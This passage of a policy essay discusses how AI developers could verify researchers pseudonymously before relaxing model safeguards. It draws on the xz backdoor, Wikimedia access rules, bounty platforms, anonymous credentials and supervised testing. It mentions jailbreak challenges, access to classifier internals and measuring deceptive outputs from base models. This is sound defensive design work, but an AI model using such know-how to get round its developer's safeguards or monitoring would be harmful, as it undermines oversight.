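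The attack combined both problems in the theory. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning a reputation. The same attacker probably invented the people who pressed Collin, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The reputation didn't restrain Jia Tan, because the attacker had earned it in order to use it for the attack. Secret entry to a great many computers would easily have been worth more than a volunteer's good name.

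A rule requiring real names, without a document check, wouldn't have helped. "Jia Tan" looks like a real name, and one contribution carried a longer version, Jia Cheong Tan. On 20 March 2024, eight days before Freund raised the alarm, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's own xz code. Jia Tan had a long public history and a working email address, and would probably have passed as a known identity. A passport check would have been a bigger obstacle, but an attacker willing to wait two years might also have obtained a false or borrowed passport. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have been a better defense, although a project with one tired volunteer could hardly have provided a second reviewer.

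Jia Tan's position as a maintainer of xz was more dangerous than most access that AI developers offer to individuals. A maintainer can change software that strangers install without thinking about it. A bug hunter who uses a model with reduced safeguards gets more help with her own work, but she can't alter the model for anybody else, and the developer can keep and check her conversations. However, anyone could inspect the code in xz, and an outsider found the backdoor, whereas only the developer can notice what a researcher does in private with Claude or GPT.

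### Wikimedia volunteers and private data

Wikipedia trusts some volunteers with information that could endanger other people. CheckUsers, for example, can see the internet addresses behind accounts when they investigate abuse. These roles generally go to editors with a long record under their username.

Volunteers have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they get access. Under Wikimedia Foundation instructions still in use in August 2026, the volunteer gives an email address, checks that a name appears in the form and signs online. The Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, then adds her username, but not her real name, to a public list. According to Wikipedia's page on access to nonpublic information, nobody gets CheckUser rights without being on that list.

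None of these steps requires a passport. The instructions mention a full name only as an example of what volunteers might add to their profile, so it isn't clear that the name on the agreement must be a legal name. They do say that she is now "legally bound", but the Foundation might struggle to enforce the agreement if it holds only a username and an email address.

The main policy dates from 2014 and was updated in 2018. In August 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation (2024) approved a framework for exceptions that lets it give private data to groups of volunteers whom the policy doesn't cover. The amount of private data has also grown. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reported that from 4 November English Wikipedia would hide the internet addresses of people who edit without logging in from everyone except administrators and people with a special permission. According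 to Sifaoui (2025), in *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*, a December update restated the rule that people with access may use the addresses only to deal with vandalism, harassment and other abuse.

A 2022 version of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Confidentiality agreement for nonpublic information* rules out applicants who live somewhere that blocks or has blocked Wikimedia sites if other people are likely to know where they live. The Foundation seems to worry that someone could put pressure on them. An editor in such a place can therefore qualify only if she has kept her location private, which a well-kept pseudonym makes easier.

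The Foundation had already had trouble with this in 2021, when it stripped the Chinese and Farsi Wikipedias of all access that required a confidentiality agreement. Within two weeks it had also locked seven users out of all its projects and removed 12 people's administrator rights, according to *Wikimedians of Mainland China were warned* (1233 and Chan, 2021; "1233" is evidently a pseudonym). The Record quotes Maggie Dennis, a vice president at the Foundation, on "infiltration of Wikimedia systems", including positions with access to personal information.

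One of the seven, an editor known as Techyan, told Fast Company Middle East that the Foundation had cancelled his conference talk and banned him weeks later. He had planned to describe how his group of mainland Chinese editors had thrived despite government restrictions. Dennis's carefully worded statement makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether all seven deserved their bans.

If the Foundation was right, long editing records had failed to reveal who was working with or under pressure from someone else. Checking passports wouldn't have revealed it either, because officials can pressure someone whose passport is genuine, and can do so more easily if they know her name. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if a government pressured a researcher who was testing an unreleased model.

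Wikimedia volunteers, like researchers with access to a model, can do harm that revoking their access won't undo. A volunteer could, for example, leak an editor's internet address to the police in a repressive country. But volunteers can expose only people who use Wikimedia's sites, whereas an exploit or a biological weapon could harm people who have never heard of the researcher or the model.

### Which kinds of access could a record earn?

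A pseudonymous record could be enough when the developer can check the work directly or limit the damage. Examples include accepting reports of flaws, deciding whose reports to read first, and inviting people to attack a model with harmless test questions. The same applies to giving extra access to retired models such as Claude Opus 3, and to base models with no unusually dangerous abilities. A good reputation on a forum such as LessWrong is probably sufficient for these purposes. The applicant would still have to prove that she controls the account, and anyone paying her would need her real name.

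When someone applies for reduced cyber safeguards, their record should supplement an identity check rather than replace it. The gain from a single serious misuse could exceed the value of most handles, and a bought account might look just like an honest one. But the record deserves more weight than Anthropic and OpenAI appear to give it. It is the only evidence that the applicant can do the work, and in the example above it raises the limit for a named person from $100,000 to $130,000. A developer could also relax its safeguards in stages, so that the applicant always has more to lose than to gain by misuse. Most criminals probably wouldn't have the patience for that, although Jia Tan would have.

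A good record under a pseudonym isn't enough to justify access to relaxed biology safeguards, unreleased models that don't refuse requests, or the inner workings of the classifiers that protect a model. One betrayal could do lasting harm, and someone might behave well for years to get the chance. A passport isn't enough either, because it doesn't show whom the researcher works for or who might be threatening her. The developer would do better to restrict her to systems it controls, log what she does, and require a second person's approval before anything leaves those systems.

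## Can a researcher be verified without telling the AI developer their name?

Bounty platforms already verify hackers without revealing their identities to companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers individuals reduced safeguards under such an arrangement. A developer could rely on a platform or university to vouch for a researcher, accept a cryptographic credential, or control the testing so closely that the researcher's name matters less. The developer would still want a way to keep banned people out and, in serious cases, a way for a court to find the researcher.

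### An intermediary that holds the name

Suppose Anthropic agreed to rely on HackerOne's identity check. The bug hunter would apply under her handle and log in to HackerOne to prove the handle was hers, and HackerOne would confirm to Anthropic that it had verified her identity. HackerOne and its vendor Veriff would know her name, while Anthropic would know her handle and see her prompts. HackerOne already prevents the staff of its customers' bounty programs from reviewing, speeding up or waiving the check.

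If Anthropic banned a pseudonymous researcher, it would block her handle. She couldn't return with a new handle verified by HackerOne, which verifies only one profile per person. But if Anthropic also accepted Bugcrowd's checks, she could try to return through Bugcrowd, unless the two platforms compared identity documents.

HackerOne could reveal her name in response to a court order, or under other conditions agreed in advance. The arrangement fails if HackerOne checks documents carelessly or a verified hacker lends out her account. It also makes her more dependent on HackerOne, because she would lose both her bounty income and her access to Claude if it banned her by mistake. She might also doubt that HackerOne would be neutral in a dispute between her and Anthropic, which is its customer.

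Persona could be the intermediary instead. It already holds the documents for Anthropic's checks, so Anthropic would mainly have to give up its right to open the records.

### A sponsor who answers for the researcher

An organization the developer trusts can sponsor, or take responsibility for, a researcher the developer can't identify. Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that universities or nonprofits could do this.

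Companies already have suitable technology. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and several AI vendors. An employee sends requests with a personal token tied to her corporate identity, and the gateway supplies the credential the vendor expects, so she never holds the vendor's key. Her token can't outlast the login behind it, and she can't extend her access by creating new tokens.

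A university or a research institute such as Anima Labs could run a similar gateway for outsiders. The sponsor would know the researcher's name and could read her prompts if it kept logs. The AI developer would see the prompts and know who the sponsor was. If the gateway attached a fixed code to each researcher's requests, the developer could ban one person by her code. Otherwise, the developer would have to either ask the sponsor to find the person responsible or cut off everyone using the gateway. The sponsor could reveal the name under a court order or the terms of its contract with the developer.

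Sponsors have reason to be cautious, because a whole laboratory could lose access over one stranger's misconduct. They would probably favor people they already know, which doesn't help an isolated hobbyist. A banned researcher could also look for a second sponsor who hadn't heard about the ban. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in systems where people vouch for each other, since someone with several separate social circles may get a credential from each.

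A friend with Defense Access can't sponsor the bug hunter under Anthropic's current rules, because approval on a personal plan covers only the applicant. HackerOne has business accounts that let a company take part under one profile and name. A small company could use such an account to hide its members' handles, but the company would get the credit for their reports.

### How an anonymous credential works

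An anonymous credential lets someone prove cryptographically that they meet a condition without revealing who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum explained the idea with paper envelopes in *Security without Identification* (1985). You write a different pseudonym for each organization on one slip of paper, then seal the slip in an envelope lined with carbon paper. A window shows only the pseudonym you use with the first organization, which stamps the envelope all over. The carbon copies the stamp's pattern onto the slip. Later you put the slip in another envelope, whose window shows the pseudonym you use with the second organization and part of the stamp. The second organization can see that you earned the stamp, but not which pseudonym you used to earn it.

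You could cheat by preparing several slips. To prevent this, Chaum proposed an agency that would give each person only one "is-a-person" stamp, after checking that their thumbprint wasn't already on file.

Modern systems use numbers instead of slips. Suppose the bug hunter's phone picks the secret number 6 and never shares it. Every organization has a public number. The phone raises that number to the power of 6, divides the result by 23 and gives the organization the remainder.

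| Organization | Its public number | To the power of 6 | Remainder it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer of the credential | 11 | 1,771,561 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15,625 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 117,649 | 4 |

To issue the credential, the issuer checks her passport, confirms that nobody has enrolled with it before, and adds 9 to a list of valid numbers. When she joins Anthropic's program, she sends 8 and proves that it comes from the same secret as a number on the issuer's list, without revealing which one. She does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more.

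A simpler proof shows how this is possible. In it, she proves that she knows the secret behind the 8, which is 6. She picks a random number, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. Anthropic replies with a random challenge, 2, and she answers with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. Anthropic checks that 5¹⁵ and 10 × 8² leave the same remainder. Both leave 19. Without the secret, she could prepare an answer to one challenge but would have to hope that Anthropic chose it. The random 3 hides the 6 in her answer. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret, so real systems use enormous numbers.

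Her secret always produces 8 at Anthropic, so she can't open a second account there and look like a new person. Cryptographers call this kind of number a nullifier. If the numbers are large enough, Anthropic and OpenAI can't tell that 8 and 4 belong to the same person, even if they compare records with the issuer.

Adler and colleagues propose using credentials of this kind to distinguish people from AI systems online. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and they suggest working out which services should accept it instead of an ID check. Two of the three lead authors, Adler and Hitzig, listed OpenAI as an affiliation. OpenAI nevertheless requires a government ID from individuals in Daybreak.

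### Bans, lost phones and rented credentials

Anthropic could ban the holder of number 8 without knowing her name. The ban is weaker if Anthropic accepts credentials from several issuers, because she can get one from each. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) gives the general limit for a related system. If issuer *i* allows each person *kᵢ* identities, the number of identities a person can have on a site is at most the sum of all the *kᵢ*. With three issuers that each allow one identity, someone banned once has two more chances. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can use the internet.

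Canceling a credential everywhere is harder. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes an allow list and a block list. The holder proves that she is on the first and not on the second, without showing her entry. The lists have to be up to date. *ShadowPath* (2026) warns services not to treat a status they can't retrieve as a confirmed cancellation, since a server failure could then look like a ban.

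If the bug hunter loses her phone, an issuer that never recorded which number was hers doesn't know which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest credentials that expire quickly, so that a lost one soon becomes useless. The issuer could also keep an encrypted record, but that record could leak.

Chaum designed a way for one company's complaint to count at another without a shared blacklist. In his example, a shop that sells goods on credit reserves a space on the customer's slip and stamps it when she pays. She can later show other shops a narrow strip across all the spaces, which proves that she has settled every debt without revealing where she shopped. AI developers could reserve a space when they grant access and stamp it after a period without violations. A developer could withhold the stamp unfairly, which would hurt the researcher with other developers too. Chaum suggested issuing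 stamps before people need them, to leave time for disputes.

If nobody has linked a researcher's name to their credential, nobody can use the credential to reveal the name. Adler and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing harm done by AI agents, that an injured person can't sue someone they can't identify and that a personhood credential doesn't identify anyone. A fully anonymous credential makes a reputation harder to replace, but it can't add the threat of a legal penalty.

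People can also rent out their credentials. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, an earlier system for proving personhood, rented their keys to others. In Porcelli's own design, a site can't distinguish a rented proof from one that a person has lent to her own software. Limiting the number of identities per person still works well against spam, because each person can rent out only a few, but it offers little protection against someone who needs only one account to write an exploit.

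Anonymous credentials seem better suited to controlling access that is expensive or easy to overuse than access that is dangerous. *STAR* (2026) proposes limiting the number of requests each user can make without identifying the user, and mentions AI services that handle sensitive subjects such as health. A similar limit on Claude Opus 3 could keep heavy users from crowding out everyone else, and it wouldn't require tracking their conversations.

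### The EU wallet in late 2026

The EU is building a system that could eventually issue such credentials to most of its residents. Each member state must provide at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and some private services must accept them a year later, according to The Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). Using a wallet is voluntary. People will be able to prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without handing over a whole document.

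EU rules also require wallets to create a separate pseudonym for each service on request, but a banned researcher could come back under a new one. Porcelli points out that users can have several pseudonyms at one service, delete them and get new ones. The specification also doesn't tie a pseudonym to the official identity that the user presents with it.

Wallet designers have discussed a pseudonym that limits how many identities one person can have at a service, and the official framework calls it necessary in the long run. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) discusses how such pseudonyms could restrict troll accounts and argues that wallets could also help people recover lost accounts. No wallet release includes the limit yet.

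Zero-knowledge proofs are closer to use. One method lets a phone prove in under a second that someone holds a valid identity credential. The published version discloses at least one fact about the holder, and the EU's reference app leaves the feature switched off. Without it, services can recognize the same person by comparing the signed data from ordinary wallet checks.

The launch is also uneven. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Six countries had test versions, 17 were working on their wallets, and Bulgaria said it would miss the deadline. A month earlier, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* put Italy, France and Finland furthest ahead and listed Greece as still testing privately, so these rankings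 may depend on what counts as ready. By November the European Commission's website listed no national wallet as certified, and one industry executive thought the formal requirements might take until late 2027 (Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*).

Germany plans to launch its EUDI Wallet on 2 January 2027 without pseudonymous logins, which it intends to add later, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. In March, an open letter published by AK Europa (2026) warned that the draft wallet rules would let very large platforms substitute their own passkey systems for real wallet support. After a vote on 18 June, the digital rights group epicenter.works said it had lost on the right to use pseudonyms.

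An AI developer would also have to register before requesting anything from a wallet, and companies that aren't registered in a member state can't sign up. Porcelli proposes letting a single registered issuer deal with the wallets. The issuer checks that someone holds an official identity and signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. Websites then accept the tokens without learning who holds them. A developer could use the tokens to limit traffic but not to ban anyone, because it couldn't link one visit to the next.

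A government that issues the official identity can also cancel it. In Porcelli's design, a person whose identity was cancelled could use the tokens she already had until they expired but couldn't get more. A researcher who uses a pseudonym because she fears her own government probably shouldn't rely on its wallet.

### Testing under supervision

A developer can also worry less about who a researcher is if the researcher works in an environment the developer controls. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge was a mild version of this, since strangers could attack the guarded model but didn't get a less restricted Claude for their own projects.

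For more sensitive work, a developer could let a researcher use an unreleased model only through a remote desktop, record the session and check any file before it leaves. The developer would see everything she did and could close the session without knowing her name. If she returned under another handle, she would get the same small allowance as any newcomer. The most dangerous models still wouldn't be safe to share with strangers, because a researcher could remember or photograph what she read.

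Alternatively, a researcher could submit tests for the developer to run, without using the model herself. Suppose she studies alignment and wants to know how often a base model produces deceptive characters. She sends 200 prompts and a scoring rule. The developer runs each prompt 50 times, scores the 10,000 answers and returns a percentage for each prompt. She never sees the answers, so she learns little that she could misuse. Nobody has to keep a record of her name, and the developer can enforce a ban by refusing her submissions.

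The drawback is that she can find only what she thought to measure. A table of percentages would not replace open-ended exploration like janus's work with GPT-3. The developer also sees her idea before she publishes it. It could leave out embarrassing results or run the tests on a different model. She could include some questions whose answers she already knows, but that would catch only careless cheating.

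Supervised testing could help the bug hunter with exploit writing, the step that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict most. A developer could have its model write and test an exploit inside a sealed copy of the vulnerable software, then tell her only whether it worked. A working exploit would confirm the flaw, although many bounty programs would still ask to see it.

### A design for the bug hunter

Suppose Anthropic wanted to give the bug hunter Defense Access without learning her name. HackerOne would be a sensible intermediary because it already knows that the name and handle belong together, so no additional company would have to learn it. The arrangement could work as follows, with illustrative numbers:

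1. HackerOne checks her passport and screens her name for sanctions. It tells Anthropic that her handle belongs to one verified adult in a country where Anthropic offers the program, and repeats this confirmation every 30 days. Her access ends if the confirmations stop.
2. She logs in to HackerOne to prove that the handle is hers. Anthropic reviews her valid reports and her signal score, giving recent work more weight.
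3. Anthropic begins with help in confirming flaws, up to a daily limit. After 90 days without a violation it raises the limit, and later considers letting her write exploits against test copies of software.
4. Anthropic logs her prompts under her handle. HackerOne can't see them.
5. If a prompt looks dangerous, Anthropic pauses the extra access but leaves her ordinary account open. She has seven days to explain, and she can appeal to a reviewer outside both companies.
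6. HackerOne reveals her name only under conditions that she accepted at the start.

HackerOne would release the researcher's name if she agreed or a court ordered it. It would also give the name to the police, but not to Anthropic, if Anthropic showed the outside reviewer logs that pointed to a serious crime. If lives were at risk, HackerOne could tell the police first and have the reviewer examine the decision afterwards. It would inform her unless the law forbade it. It wouldn't release the name over an ordinary ban, a mistaken report or public criticism of Anthropic.

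Older work should still receive some weight. *Stranded Credentials* (2026) studied medals on the data science platform Kaggle and found that they remained informative about their holders' later performance even as AI tools spread. The problems it found came from how the platform weighted and displayed old medals. HackerOne's signal score covers only one year, so it would be a poor summary of eight years' work.

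Anthropic would know her handle in this design. A more private version could use her record to certify her as "experienced tier", for example, without naming the account, much as *πCreds* (2026) proposes to compute credentials from people's private data. That would probably be wasted effort for this hunter, since her prompts could reveal her handle anyway.

| Part of the design or alternative to it | State in late November 2026 |
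|---|---|
| A platform verifies hackers and hides their names from customers | In use at HackerOne |
| A score under a handle decides who may report | In use at Node.js |
| Staff reach AI models through a gateway without holding the vendor's key | Described for a company in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* |
| Blind-signed tokens | In use at Cloudflare and Apple, but they vouch for a device or a solved puzzle, according to Porcelli |
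| EU wallet pseudonyms limited per person | Proposed |
| An AI developer relies on a platform's ID check when it reduces safeguards | Hypothetical |
| An outside reviewer decides when to reveal a researcher's name | Hypothetical |

### Could the design survive trouble?

Anthropic requires a paid plan, and paying by bank card would normally put her name in its billing records. HackerOne could instead collect the fee, perhaps from her bounties, and pay Anthropic on her behalf.

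Sanctions law gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to object to the arrangement. HackerOne can compare her name with the sanctions list at the start and whenever the list changes, and tell Anthropic the result. But Anthropic would still be providing the service, so it could be liable if HackerOne missed a match. It would want a contract that lets it audit the screening, perhaps by having an outside firm test HackerOne with invented names that resemble listed ones. The audits would also be evidence that Anthropic had controls in place, though they wouldn't guarantee leniency.

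The researcher could sign a non-disclosure agreement under her handle, while HackerOne kept a matching copy with her legal name. If she broke the agreement, Anthropic would have to get her name through a court, but the delay would matter little for damages, since it would seek those after the leak anyway. To stop an imminent leak, Anthropic could close her access at once and send her a legal demand through HackerOne's forwarding address while it waited for her name.

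A physical security key would keep a thief who had only her password out of her account. A login from a new device could trigger another selfie check at HackerOne, which would tell Anthropic only whether it was the same person. HackerOne could also help her recover the account if she lost the key, because it knows who she is. If a thief still got in, anything they did would appear under her handle, so the reviewer should hear her explanation before releasing her name to the police, except in an emergency.

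A sale is harder to prevent than a theft, because she could take the selfies for the buyer. Anthropic might notice that she had suddenly changed her working hours or the kinds of software she examined. But honest people change their habits too, so Anthropic should ask questions before banning her.

A breach at HackerOne could expose her name and handle together. The design wouldn't fix this, because HackerOne has to link the two every time it pays her. HackerOne could ask Veriff to delete the passport images after each check, and it could keep its record of who has special AI access separate from its payment records. The breach wouldn't expose her prompts, because HackerOne never had them.

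An unpaid alignment researcher could have better protection. A nonprofit intermediary wouldn't need to link her name to her handle for payments, so it could encrypt the link and split the key among three trustees, any two of whom could unlock it. Chaum mentions this technique for backing up personal keys. In one version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each trustee knows one point on the line. Two trustees can draw the line and find the key, but one trustee can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. A thief who copied the nonprofit's files would find names and handles but couldn't match them, unless they had matching enrollment dates. The nonprofit could prevent such matching by leaving out the dates and adding new people in large groups.
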